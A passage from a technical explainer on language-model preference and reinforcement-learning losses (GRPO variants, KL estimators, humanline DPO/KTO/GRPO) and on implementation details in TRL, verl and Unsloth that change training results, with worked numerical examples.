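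An older edition of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives the original per-response formula, while the 2026 edition averages over all tokens. verl also averages over all tokens by default, and its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* warns that the original version may be unstable when the model writes long chains of reasoning. Elsewhere, verl's documentation describes this default as matching the recommendations of both Dr. GRPO and DAPO. That is accurate for DAPO but only approximate for Dr. GRPO. verl's `seq-mean-token-sum` option is closer, differing from Dr. GRPO's average only by the constant length divisor.

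The result also depends on which tokens are averaged. For one token-level loss, Swift's *Loss Types* specifies an average over the response tokens from all processes. If each of two devices held one of the example's responses and averaged over only its own tokens, the combined result would be +0.09 again. According to Hugging Face, TRL does not average across accumulated batches, so a run that accumulates gradients from very small batches can behave more like the original formula.

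Setting `loss_type="dapo"` in TRL selects only DAPO's loss averaging. Users have to make three other changes themselves to follow DAPO more closely. They have to raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, exclude truncated responses from the loss and add a penalty for overlong responses. TRL does not support DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose responses all get the same reward.

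### Changes to the clipping

Other GRPO variants change the ratio or the clipping limits. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. In the example, the two responses' ratios are still 1.105 and 0.928. But Hugging Face's listed settings for GSPO clip the ratio to between 0.9997 and 1.0004, so both responses would stop contributing to training, while GRPO would still train on every token. Copying a clipping limit from one method to the other would either stop training or leave it nearly unrestricted.

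The limit also varies widely within GRPO. For DeepSeek-R1, Hugging Face quotes an ε of 10, which gives a clipping range of −9 to 11 for the probability ratio. The ratio is never negative, so the lower limit has no effect, and a token with a positive advantage can become 11 times as probable before clipping takes effect.

Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO) replaces the sudden cut-off of clipping with a gradual one. With its default setting for positive advantages, a token with a ratio of 1.3 keeps about 98 per cent of its unclipped gradient, and one with a ratio of 4 keeps about 18 per cent. Ordinary clipping at 1.2 would reduce both gradients to zero.

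### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the reward's scale, but it also changes how much each prompt counts. Consider two prompts with eight responses each, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0:

| | One of eight correct | Four of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages without division | +0.875 and −0.125 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
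| Sum of absolute advantages | 1.75 | 4.0 |
| Advantages with division | +2.65 and −0.38 | +1 and −1 |
| Sum of absolute advantages | 5.3 | 8.0 |

The harder prompt has 44 per cent as much total weight as the other one without division, and 66 per cent with it. A very easy prompt with seven correct answers gets the same increase. The Dr. GRPO paper identified this difficulty bias.

Reward models create a further problem because they rarely give two responses the same score. In a group of two, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of −1 and +1, so a difference that may be noise affects the policy update as much as a clear preference.

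TRL can skip the division, or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the 44 per cent ratio between the two prompts and still cancels the reward's scale. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists division by the group's standard deviation and DAPO's averaging as defaults. EasyDeL has the same two defaults, and a run that uses them matches neither the original GRPO nor Dr. GRPO.

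The example configuration for Dr. GRPO in the *Paper Index* selects Dr. GRPO's averaging but does not turn off the division. Under the default that Unsloth lists, it would therefore implement only half of the method. Setting `scale_rewards=False` explicitly would add the other half.

### The KL term in the loss

PPO subtracts its KL penalty from the reward. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss, so training follows the gradient of the estimator itself, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. The PPO estimators k1 and k3 both show this, and a third one, k2, is half the squared log-ratio:

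```
k2 = ½ · ( log[ π_θ / π_ref ] )²
```

The two-response prompt from the first section, where probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 became 0.8 and 0.2, is small enough to check by hand. The last column gives the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of the first response, for responses drawn from the current policy:

| | Average value | Gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.19 | 0.22 |
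| k1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

In the loss, k1 pushes every sampled response down equally, and these pushes cancel on average, so it estimates the drift correctly but does nothing to limit it. k2 gives a slightly wrong estimate of the drift but has the correct gradient. k3, the estimator in the original GRPO, has the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which also pulls the policy back but with a different strength. The best estimator therefore depends on whether it is used in the loss or the reward, since k1 is the one that works properly in PPO's reward.

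verl's *Config Explanation* offers all three, with k3 under the name `low_var_kl`. Adding a plus sign, as in `k3+`, keeps k3's reported value but trains with k2's gradient.

Sampling responses from an older policy adds another error, because the average is then over the wrong distribution. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects this by multiplying k3 by the ratio between the current and old policies, and TRL now does so by default. If the gradient also flows through that ratio, this corrects the gradient too. The gradient in the example becomes 0.22, even when the two policies are identical.

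This matters only if the user turns on the KL penalty. TRL sets β to 0 by default, and Hugging Face cites several studies that found the KL term unnecessary for GRPO. verl also leaves it off by default, although a comment in its sample configuration marks the setting as "True for GRPO". A verl user who selects GRPO's advantages without changing that setting therefore trains without the penalty.

Without the KL penalty, GRPO doesn't need a frozen reference model. If a program checks the answers, the policy may be the only model in training. However, TRL logs the KL divergence only when β is above zero, so nothing measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

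### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Online training often generates text with one engine, such as vLLM, that is built for speed, and computes gradients with another that is built for numerical precision. Both engines hold the same weights, but they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When they do, the responses come from a different distribution from the one assumed in the loss.

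The differences compound over a response. If the training engine gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1 per cent higher than the generation engine does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each response's contribution by the ratio of its two probabilities. An unlimited ratio could let a few responses dominate an update, so libraries offer two ways to restrain it:

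- Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio. With a cap of 2, the response above would count twice instead of 2.7 times.
- Masked importance sampling discards anything outside a range such as 0.5 to 2, so the same response would not count at all.

Either method can use one ratio per response or one per token. Neither method would change the token ratios of 1.001 in the example. Token-level correction is less noisy, but according to an analysis cited by Hugging Face, it is unsound for language models because it leaves the gradient biased. TRL applies truncated importance sampling by default when vLLM generates the responses. verl's sample configuration uses token-level weights with a cap of 2.

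Some developers reduce the mismatch at its source by making the generation engine more precise or fully deterministic, which slows it down. The training code can also cause a mismatch even when there is no separate generation engine. PyTorch warns in its GRPO documentation that mixing training and evaluation modes is a common reason for unstable runs. The two modes differ in features such as dropout, which Huang and colleagues turned off in PPO because it made the ratios random.

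By 2026, the two libraries' documented settings had converged on several points:

| | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | all tokens | all tokens |
| KL term in the loss | off | off |
| Updates per generated batch | 1 | 4 in the sample configuration |
| Correction for the generation engine | on with vLLM | token-level in the sample configuration |

Clipping can affect training in verl's sample configuration, which splits 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, but not under TRL's default of one update.

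### Probability weighting

The humanline variants come from the part of prospect theory that KTO left out. People tend to give extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify, and moderate outcomes less. Tversky and Kahneman described this with a function of the cumulative probability a, the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome:

```
Ω(a) = a^γ / ( a^γ + (1 − a)^γ )^(1/γ)
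```

The weight of a gain is Ω applied to the probability of an outcome at least as good, minus Ω applied to the probability of a strictly better one. If γ is 1, the weights equal the true probabilities, but γ is below 1 for most people. Liu and colleagues use the example of a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of paying $50, a 20 per cent chance of paying $100, and a 20 per cent chance of losing $100. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for gains was γ = 0.61, which gives Ω(0.8) = 0.61 and Ω(0.2) = 0.26. The $100 prize therefore has a weight of 0.26 instead of its true probability of 0.2, and the $50 prize has a weight of 0.61 − 0.26 = 0.35 instead of 0.6.

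For language models, the outcome is again the log-ratio between policy and reference model. Liu and colleagues show that training on responses from some distribution Q approximates the utility people perceive if Q is close to the perceived distribution ω:

```
| perceived utility − utility under Q |  ≤  max|v| · √( 2 · KL(ω ‖ Q) )
```

If the value function v stays between −1 and 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the two utilities differ by at most 0.2. Liu and colleagues then argue that responses from the current policy (on-policy responses) are closer to ω than responses from other models. Good responses from a weaker model tend to have log-ratios that are too low, because the weaker model gives them a higher probability than the policy does. Good responses from a stronger model tend to have log-ratios that are too high.

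In the abstract, Liu and colleagues say they "prove" that on-policy sampling is the better approximation, but the inequality shows only that a close distribution is good enough. The claim that the policy's own distribution is closer depends on an illustration and on the assumption that people's perceptions start from the current policy's probabilities. The bound is also of little use when v can take very large values, as DPO's log-sigmoid can, and it treats the perceived weights as a probability distribution, although the weights of a gamble with both gains and losses need not add up to one.

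### Clipping as a limiting case

Nobody can sample directly from the perceived distribution, so Liu and colleagues propose imitating it by ignoring some tokens. Their method, humanline sampling, rejects a token at random if

```
π_θ/π_ref < M_P · B_P     or     π_ref/π_θ < M_R · B_R
```

M_P and M_R are upper limits on the two ratios. B_P and B_R are random numbers between 0 and 1 drawn from Beta distributions, whose shape depends on two parameters. A rejected token stays in the response but contributes no gradient.

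The rejection rule reduces to PPO's clipping range when its thresholds are no longer random. Suppose M_P is 5 and B_P has a mean of 0.16. The average threshold is 5 × 0.16 = 0.8, but individual thresholds vary. Increasing both parameters of the Beta distribution in proportion keeps the mean at 0.16 and reduces the variation. In the limit, the first condition rejects all tokens with a ratio below 0.8, and only those. The same construction for the second condition gives an upper bound of 1.2.

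The proof shows that clipping belongs to the same mathematical family as humanline sampling, but not that clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 matches human perception. When Liu and colleagues derive the rejection rule from the human weighting function, the Beta distribution has parameters γ and 1, with γ no greater than 1. Clipping arises only as both parameters grow without bound, far outside that range.

### The two humanline changes

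A humanline variant adds two operations to an existing loss:

```
at each training step:
    d_t = log π_θ(y_t|…) − log π_ref(y_t|…)      for every token
    d_t = clip( d_t, −1.5, +1.5 )                humanline clipping
    compute the loss from the clipped values, then its gradient
    every k steps: copy the policy's weights
                   into the reference model      humanline syncing
    update the policy
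```

Clipping the log-ratio to ±1.5 limits each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. The running example's tokens are well inside this range if each response's log-ratio is spread evenly across its tokens. If a single token accounted for the chosen response's entire log-ratio of +2, clipping would reduce that log-ratio to 1.5, lower the DPO margin from 0.5 to 0.45, and stop the token from contributing to training.

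Humanline clipping applies before the loss and ignores whether the response was good or bad. Unlike PPO's clipping, it therefore also stops training from lowering the probability of an unwanted token that has become much more probable. GRPO's humanline variant clips twice, first to the wide range and then to GRPO's usual one. In KTO, humanline clipping also applies to the log-ratios that estimate the reference point.

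The trainer copies the policy's weights into the reference model after computing the loss but before updating the policy. With k = 1, the reference model is therefore always one update behind the policy. If the trainer copied the weights after each update instead, the two models would be identical at each loss calculation, and every ratio would be 1.

In DPO, humanline syncing means the policy can drift farther than β suggests, as with TRL's `sync_ref_model` option. With k = 1, the margin reflects only the latest update, so each pair's weight in the gradient stays near 0.5. Humanline GRPO has no fixed anchor either, because Liu and colleagues also use the synced reference model for the KL penalty. The method may succeed simply because syncing maintains a training signal that would otherwise fade. The experiments don't separate this simpler explanation from the psychological one.

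Losses without a reference model, such as SimPO, cannot have a humanline variant, which also rules out ORPO.

### Results on following instructions

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. For the online runs, they took the same prompts, generated eight responses to each from the policy, and used the same reward model to pick the best and worst. This makes the online and offline data unusually comparable. GPT-4.1 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, which reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for response length:

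| Win rate (%) | Offline | Offline + humanline | Online | Online + humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, length-adjusted | 18.07 | 24.82 | 24.96 | 26.84 |
| KTO, length-adjusted | 17.40 | 22.19 | 22.45 | 22.79 |
| GRPO, length-adjusted | 15.52 | 25.24 | 25.05 | 26.10 |
| DPO, raw | 16.07 | 20.18 | 22.99 | 23.64 |
| KTO, raw | 14.13 | 14.70 | 19.47 | 18.78 |
| GRPO, raw | 12.61 | 18.11 | 18.82 | 21.57 |

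On length-adjusted win rates, online training did 1.3 to 1.6 times as well as offline training, and the humanline variants closed almost the entire gap without generating new responses. On raw win rates, they closed about 60 per cent of the gap for DPO but only about a tenth for KTO. The humanline KTO model wrote the shortest responses in the comparison, and the length adjustment compensates for that, so whether it matches online KTO depends on whether one accepts the adjustment.

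Besides the two changes, Liu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and gradient norm limit for each variant, and they advise users to do the same. For KTO, the norm limit was 1 offline, 4 with humanline and 0.5 online. Offline GRPO also needed a wider clipping range.

In the ablations, syncing accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, humanline training did no better than ordinary offline training, but syncing without clipping still did worse than online training. Syncing every four steps worked as well as syncing every step, and performance declined at longer intervals. The exact clipping limits had little effect. The best setting, ±1.5, is symmetric on the log scale, although Liu and colleagues call the clipping asymmetric because the two limits are set separately. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human* explains the uneven limits as a way to mimic human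 bias.

The evidence that the order of syncing and updating matters is weaker. Liu and colleagues found that humanline syncing did much better than Gorbatovski and colleagues' method, which copies the weights after the update. But they synced the latter only every 1,024 steps, so the test changed the frequency as well as the order. One pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes only about 313 steps, so the figure may refer to 1,024 examples, or 32 steps. A cleaner test would keep the interval at four steps and change only the order.

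Humanline GRPO took about twice as long as offline GRPO because copying the weights takes time, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO. The claim that humanline training is up to six times faster than online training is based on these figures. Large systems often generate responses and train at the same time, but the online baseline did not, so the advantage over a well-optimised system would probably be smaller.

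### Which offline data are good enough

Humanline training does not rescue poor data. When Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B-Instruct with DPO, the source of the responses mattered as much as the method:

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.90 | 35.45 |
| Offline, Llama-3-8B responses | 48.59 | 32.36 |
| Offline + humanline, Llama-3-8B responses | 56.27 | 44.49 |
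| Offline, Gemma-2-9B responses | 56.58 | 45.17 |
| Offline + humanline, Gemma-2-9B responses | 67.45 | 61.37 |
| Online | 66.49 | 74.22 |

Humanline training on the Llama responses did about as well as ordinary offline training on the Gemma responses. Humanline training matched online training on the length-adjusted measure only when it used the Gemma responses, and even then its raw win rate was 13 points lower.

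Liu and colleagues suggest checking the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives the responses before training. In their data, the lowest quarter ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, and training on it gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. They attribute this to more frequent clipping, which leaves fewer tokens to learn from. Both responses in the running example average −1.0, so they would be near the bottom of that quarter. The check takes little compute, but a cut-off from one model and dataset may not suit another.

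### Mathematical reasoning

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. They generated responses during training rather than using a fixed dataset, but did so every 64 steps instead of every step. Each round produced 64 times as many responses, so the total amount of data stayed the same, but some of it was up to 63 updates old.

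Ordinary GRPO earned significantly lower rewards under this schedule. Humanline GRPO caught up with the fully online run within 1,000 steps, and after 1,600 steps both scored 0.593 ± 0.019 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. That uncertainty could hide a real difference of a few percentage points. The result supports sampling less often, which lets generation and training overlap, but it doesn't show that a policy can learn mathematics as well from another model's answers as from its own.

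Syncing at every step, which worked best for instruction following, made the rewards collapse in this experiment, while intervals of 12 to 24 steps were stable. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the smaller model, but the task, the reward and the codebase also changed, so these runs don't show which interval a new project needs. A longer interval is a safer starting point because it is less likely to make the rewards collapse, though it slows learning.

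Liu and colleagues present the match with online training as an empirical regularity, not a guarantee, and leave open whether some tasks require on-policy data. They also acknowledge that a theory of monetary gambles may not extend to generated text. This doubt is stronger for mathematics, where a program judges the answers and no person perceives their probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases may still matter there because the reasoning is in human language, but they do not test this.

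Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined online and humanline alignment by training on responses from a slightly older version of the model. This is weak evidence of adoption because it comes from one of the method's inventors. Many asynchronous systems also train on slightly old responses, so the description does not establish that GLM-5's developers used humanline syncing or clipping.

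## Implementation choices that affect every loss

Every loss in this family takes token log-probabilities as input, so an implementation must also define how to turn a conversation into tokens, which tokens to include, how to combine their log-probabilities into a score, and how to average the results into a gradient. Two programs can implement the same formula correctly and still train different models because they differ at one of these steps.

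Published measurements of these differences are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from release notes, documentation and source code, which can show that two programs differ but not how much the difference changes a trained model. For many of the choices below, working out the effect on the loss by hand is the best guide available.

### From text to tokens

A chat template turns a list of messages into one string, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Model families use different templates, and some templates add a default system message that the dataset doesn't contain. If a developer trains with one template and evaluates with another, the evaluation prompts contain markers unfamiliar to the model, and its score may drop for reasons unrelated to the loss.

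TRL's DPO trainer applies the chat template automatically when the dataset stores messages. Before release 0.12.0, users had to do this themselves, and Hugging Face's notes for that release include the old recipe. It rendered the prompt, rendered the whole conversation, and then cut as many characters from the front of the conversation as the rendered prompt contained. This works only if the rendered conversation begins with exactly the rendered prompt. If the prompt renders ten characters longer on its own than inside the conversation, the recipe also removes the first ten characters of the response.

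Many tokenizers add a start token to every text, and many chat templates already contain one, so applying the template and then tokenizing the result with default settings can produce two. The policy and the reference model both receive the duplicate, so the log-ratios still start at zero and the error is easy to miss. If the software that serves the model adds only one start token, the model's inputs will differ from those it was trained on. TRL made the start token configurable in release 0.7.5, according to Hugging Face's *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, `DPOTrainer` enhancements, automatic tags for `xxxTrainer`*. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how a duplicate start token affects preference training.

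The boundary between prompt and response can also change the tokens. Hugging Face's DPO example puts the space at the start of the response, so "The sky is" precedes " blue." Many tokenizers have a single token for a word with its leading space. If the dataset puts the space at the end of the prompt instead, and the program tokenizes the two parts separately, the model gets a different sequence for the same visible text. If a dataset omits the prompt column and stores two complete texts, the trainer has to infer where the prompt ends. Hugging Face recommends an explicit prompt.

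Padding, which makes the sequences in a batch equally long, can interfere with the end token, as Huang and colleagues warned. TRL pads with the end token when the tokenizer has no padding token. This is safe if the program masks padding by position, but if it masks every token with the padding token's ID, it also masks the real end tokens. TRL 0.7.5 added a warning to one of its data-preparation classes for when the padding and end tokens are the same.

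### Which tokens count

Preference losses normally score only the response. Suppose a program also counts the running example's prompt, which has 30 tokens, a log-probability of −60 under the policy and −62 under the reference model. The consequences depend on the loss:

| | Response only | Prompt included |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| KTO loss for the chosen response, z0 = 0.5 | 0.463 | 0.413 |
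| KTO loss for the rejected response, z0 = 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.463 |
| Gap between average log-ratios | 0.175 | 0.094 |
| SFT loss on the chosen response | 0.9 | 1.56 |

This masking error doesn't affect DPO because both responses follow the same prompt. The prompt adds 2 nats to each log-ratio, and subtracting one log-ratio from the other removes them from the loss and the gradient. KTO scores each response separately, so the extra 2 nats remain. If the estimate of z0 contains the same error, the average shift in the microbatch cancels, but differences between prompts do not. A masking error could therefore go unnoticed in a DPO project and start to matter when somebody adds an SFT term or switches to KTO.

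Truncation removes tokens from the score. By default, TRL limits the prompt and response to a combined 1,024 tokens and keeps the start of the sequence, so a 1,000-token prompt leaves room for only 24 response tokens. The running example's chosen response fits, but the rejected one loses its last 16 tokens and its end token. If the rejected response's log-ratio is spread evenly across its tokens, it changes from −3 to −1.8, and the DPO loss rises from 0.474 to 0.521.

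If a prompt has 1,024 tokens or more, truncation removes both responses entirely. Both log-ratios are then zero, and the pair adds a constant 0.693 to the DPO loss without training the policy. Computing an average log-probability would require dividing by zero. Keeping the end of the sequence instead preserves the responses but can delete the system message or the question. Hugging Face has deprecated that option in TRL and plans to remove it in version 2, so scripts that use it will eventually need another way to shorten prompts.

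Truncation can remove image tokens and cause an error in models that process images, so Hugging Face recommends turning off the length limit for these models. Custom batching code must truncate each sequence before padding it, because TRL's trainer doesn't shorten batches afterwards.

### Sums, averages and length bias

DPO sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1 nats, a 20-token response gains 2 nats and a 200-token response gains 20. Small changes to each token can therefore produce a large margin on long responses, which also contribute more token gradients to each update. This is one source of length bias, the tendency of training to respond to length as well as quality.

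Dividing by the number of tokens removes this dependence on length but changes the meaning of β. The running example's average log-ratios are +0.1 and −0.075, so the gap between them is 0.175 instead of 5. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.0175 and the DPO loss is 0.684, barely below its starting value. Restoring the original margin of 0.5 would require a β of about 2.9. If β stays at 0.1, the weight on a pair falls to 0.1 only when the gap reaches 22 nats per token, so in practice the weight never fades.

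TRL offers length-normalised DPO as `sigmoid_norm` and credits the idea to Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). SimPO also drops the reference model and subtracts a target margin, γ, according to the formula in *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). For the running example, SimPO gives a gap of −0.9 + 1.075 = 0.175 before scaling, the same as length-normalised DPO. The gaps match only because the reference model gave both responses the same average log-probability. If its averages had been −1.0 and −1.2, length-normalised DPO would have had a gap of −0.025, and SimPO's would still have been 0.175.

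### IPO and its target margin

The choice between sums and averages matters most in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which a team at DeepMind proposed as a remedy for overfitting in DPO. IPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error and gives the gap a finite target, which DPO lacks:

```
h     = log[ π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log[ π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ]
L_IPO = average of ( h − 1/(2β) )²
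```

Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) describes the DeepMind team's example in which three options are ranked consistently. DPO pushed the probability of the best option almost to 1 regardless of regularisation strength, whereas IPO's final probabilities depended on it. Argilla adds that the theory had more support than the experiments did, and that Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, responded to the criticism with modifications to DPO.

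With β = 0.1, the target is 5, which happens to be the running example's gap. If the program sums log-probabilities, IPO's loss is zero and training leaves the pair alone. If it averages them, the pair is nowhere near the target:

| | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, h | 5 | 0.175 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| IPO loss | 0 | 23.3 |
| IPO loss before training | 25 | 25 |
| β at which this pair meets its target | 0.1 | 2.9 |

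With averaging, a target of 5 is hardly a limit. The chosen response's average log-probability under the reference model is −1.0, and no probability exceeds 1, so its average log-ratio can't rise above +1.0. Even then, the rejected response would have to supply the other 4 nats per token, and its total log-ratio would fall to −160. A value of β tuned for one version is therefore almost no help in choosing β for the other.

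TRL added IPO in release 0.7.5 and corrected it in release 0.7.11, in early 2024. The notes for the later release, *DPO important fixes*, report that the correction led to "consistent results" in new experiments but don't describe the error. The correction was probably a change from summing log-probabilities to averaging them, because a later documentation page, *TPO Trainer*, describes the IPO option in a related trainer as using length-normalised log-probabilities. In March 2024, Argilla was still telling readers to install TRL's development version because of a discrepancy in IPO.

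Xiao and colleagues write IPO with the probabilities of whole responses, which means summing token log-probabilities, and IPO's derivation treats a response as a single action, with no tokens to average over. The case for averaging is practical, so the published equation doesn't settle which version is right. It's worth checking whether an IPO result came from TRL 0.7.5 to 0.7.10, since those versions predate the correction. The parameter's name can also mislead. TRL calls it `beta`, but the IPO paper calls it τ, and TRL sets it to 0.1 by default for both IPO and DPO even though it plays a different role in each.

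### Averaging across microbatches

Gradient accumulation should give the same result as processing one large batch, but for a loss that averages over tokens, it does so only if the trainer handles the token counts correctly.

In supervised fine-tuning, one microbatch might have 100 response tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another might have 900 response tokens with an average loss of 1.0.

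```
one large batch:       (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0) / 1,000  =  1.1
average of averages:   (2.0 + 1.0) / 2                  =  1.5
```

The second calculation weights each token by 1/200 in the small microbatch and 1/1,800 in the large one, instead of 1/1,000 in both. A token in the small microbatch therefore counts nine times as much as one in the large. The logged loss is also wrong, but the unequal weights matter more because they change what the model learns.

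In late 2024, developers found that widely used training code, including Hugging Face's, averaged the microbatches' mean losses. The fix is to count the tokens in all the microbatches first and divide each microbatch's summed loss by that total. Two changes in TRL 0.12.0 relate to this fix. According to Hugging Face's notes, the release added a value called `num_items_in_batch` and began to require version 4.46 or later of Transformers, the library that supplies TRL's basic training loop. The notes don't explain either change, so a reader comparing results from before and after the release could easily miss the fix.

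Standard DPO largely avoids this error because it averages over pairs, and each pair counts once however many tokens it has. Microbatches of four pairs each therefore give the correct average loss. The error returns if the last microbatch is smaller. For example, if it has only one pair, that pair counts as much as four pairs in another microbatch. The error also affects the token-averaged forms of PPO and GRPO, and any SFT term that averages over tokens, including one added to DPO. In a combined loss, the balance between the SFT and preference terms can therefore depend on how the developer divides the batch.

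The same arithmetic applies across devices. TRL averages tokens across devices by default, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* divides by the number of valid tokens in the global batch. The policy losses in verl take the averaging rule as an argument, `loss_agg_mode`, which makes the choice easier to find and report.

A related mistake is to sum the microbatch losses without dividing. Eight microbatches with a DPO loss of 0.693 each then give a total of 5.545. AdamW largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so training may still work. But gradient-norm clipping is applied before AdamW, and it would shrink many gradients that should have been left unchanged.

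### Precision and dropout

Training code mostly uses fp32, a 32-bit number format with about seven significant decimal digits, and bf16, a 16-bit format with between two and three. Lower precision saves memory and time, but it can harm preference training in two places.

The sequence log-probability is one quantity that bf16 rounding can distort. Between 32 and 64, bf16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so rounding could shift the running example's −43 by up to 0.125. A response ten times as long would have a log-probability around −430, where the spacing is 2. Rounding could then shift each model's log-probability by up to 1 nat and the log-ratio by up to 2, which is as large as the chosen response's log-ratio in the running example. NVIDIA's code avoids this by converting the model's raw outputs to fp32 before computing log-probabilities.

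Rounding can also erase updates to the weights. Around 0.01, bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. At DPO's usual learning rate of 1e-6, AdamW changes a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step, so a weight of 0.01 stored in bf16 would round back to its old value every time. Mixed-precision training solves this by keeping the weights in fp32 and using bf16 only for the calculations that take the most compute.

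In TRL, which of these happens depends on how the user loads the model. If the user gives the trainer a model's name, TRL loads the weights in fp32 and trains in mixed precision. If the user loads the model first and passes it to the trainer, recent versions of Transformers use the format specified in the model's configuration, often bf16. Two scripts that look equivalent can therefore store their weights in different formats.

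One user reported in an experiment log, *TRL/Original DPO*, that the original DPO code in fp32, with two full models, did much better than TRL with LoRA and bf16. The library, the precision and the training method all changed together, so we can't tell which of them was responsible. The result is still a reason not to treat a lower-memory configuration as a replication.

TRL turns dropout off in both the policy and the reference model by default. If a program leaves it on, this can be hard to detect from the average loss. For example, if dropout adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 nats to the gap between the two log-ratios, the average DPO loss at the start rises only from 0.693 to about 0.698. IPO is more sensitive because it uses a squared error, so the same noise raises its starting loss from 25 to 29.

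### Where the reference values come from

Cached reference log-probabilities are valid only for the tokens they were computed on, so changing the chat template, tokenizer or length limit makes them stale. Suppose somebody caches −40 for the running example's rejected response, then lowers the length limit so that only 24 of its 40 tokens remain. At the start of training, the policy gives those 24 tokens a log-probability of −24. The program then computes a log-ratio of −24 − (−40) = +16, although the policy and reference model are identical. The first DPO loss for the pair is 1.784.

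Stale reference log-probabilities can also come from the dataset itself. Since release 0.7.5, TRL's DPO trainer has been able to use values stored there, so a dataset from someone else may carry values from a different set-up. TRL can't precompute the values for a streamed dataset, and it doesn't allow caching when the reference model changes during training, since the cache would go out of date at the first change.

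Switching off a LoRA adapter, the small set of added matrices, gives the right reference model only if the adapter is new, because a new adapter contributes nothing at the start of training. If the adapter already contains the result of SFT, switching it off gives the pretrained model rather than the SFT model. The policy then starts with nonzero log-ratios, and DPO counts the changes made by SFT as drift from the reference. The developer can avoid this by merging the SFT adapter into the base model first, or by keeping a frozen copy of the adapter as the reference.

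The first loss value shows whether a given version of TRL uses the starting policy as the default reference for a given adapter. Since release 0.7.11, TRL has raised an error when a user supplies both a reference model and a configuration for a new adapter, so a script that ran under an earlier version may stop with this error.

Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 1e-5 for LoRA adapters, ten times TRL's default for DPO. Merging the adapter into bf16 weights after training can round away small changes, so the saved model may differ slightly from the one the developer evaluated during training. Intermediate checkpoints from HALOs contain only the adapter, according to *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*.

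### Kernels, nondeterminism and the choice of backend

Fixing the random seed is not enough to make two runs identical. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Fast GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation such as attention, often change the order, and some don't use the same order every time. TRL sets the seed to 42 by default but leaves its option for full determinism off.

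The kernel can also vary without the user choosing it. HALOs uses FlashAttention, a faster and more memory-efficient implementation of attention, by default for only some classes of model, so a comparison between two base models may include a difference in kernels. In TRL, the optional Liger kernels limit the DPO trainer to one loss type at a time and cannot be used with cached reference values, so turning them on may force other changes.

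Kernels can have bugs as well as rounding differences. TRL 0.7.11, which corrected IPO, also fixed what TRL called important bugs in DPO with adapters and FlashAttention, including one that affected Mistral models.

Besides swapping individual kernels, Unsloth modifies the Transformers library for the whole program when a script imports it. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) warn that two scripts with identical settings can train differently if they import their libraries in different orders. Their toolkit, AlignTune, runs the same experiment with either TRL or Unsloth as its "backend", the software that does the training, and blocks Unsloth's modifications when the user selects TRL.

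Lyngkhoi and colleagues used AlignTune to compare the two backends on DPO and GRPO:

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-2 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Data | Intel Orca preference pairs | 1,000 GSM8K problems |
| Precision | 4-bit base model | bf16 mixed precision |
| LoRA rank | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 5e-5 | 5e-6 |
| Length | 500 steps | at most 200 steps |
| Seed | "Default" | 42 |

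One comparison of training backends reports similar reward margins, preference accuracies and win rates for DPO. It also reports similar accuracy for GRPO, with Unsloth 1.28 times as fast, though Hugging Face's documentation advertises a speed-up of up to two times. The paper concludes that researchers can choose a backend for its efficiency without confounding a comparison of algorithms.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Lyngkhoi and colleagues built AlignTune and promote its interchangeable backends. They show the backend results in charts and describe no repeated runs, so a small backend effect can't be distinguished from run-to-run variation. Unsloth also uses TRL's trainers, so similar results are less surprising than they would be from two independent programs. In their isolation test, TRL runs with the blocking turned on matched an environment without Unsloth. They didn't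 measure how much results change when Unsloth's modifications do leak in, which is the danger they warn about.

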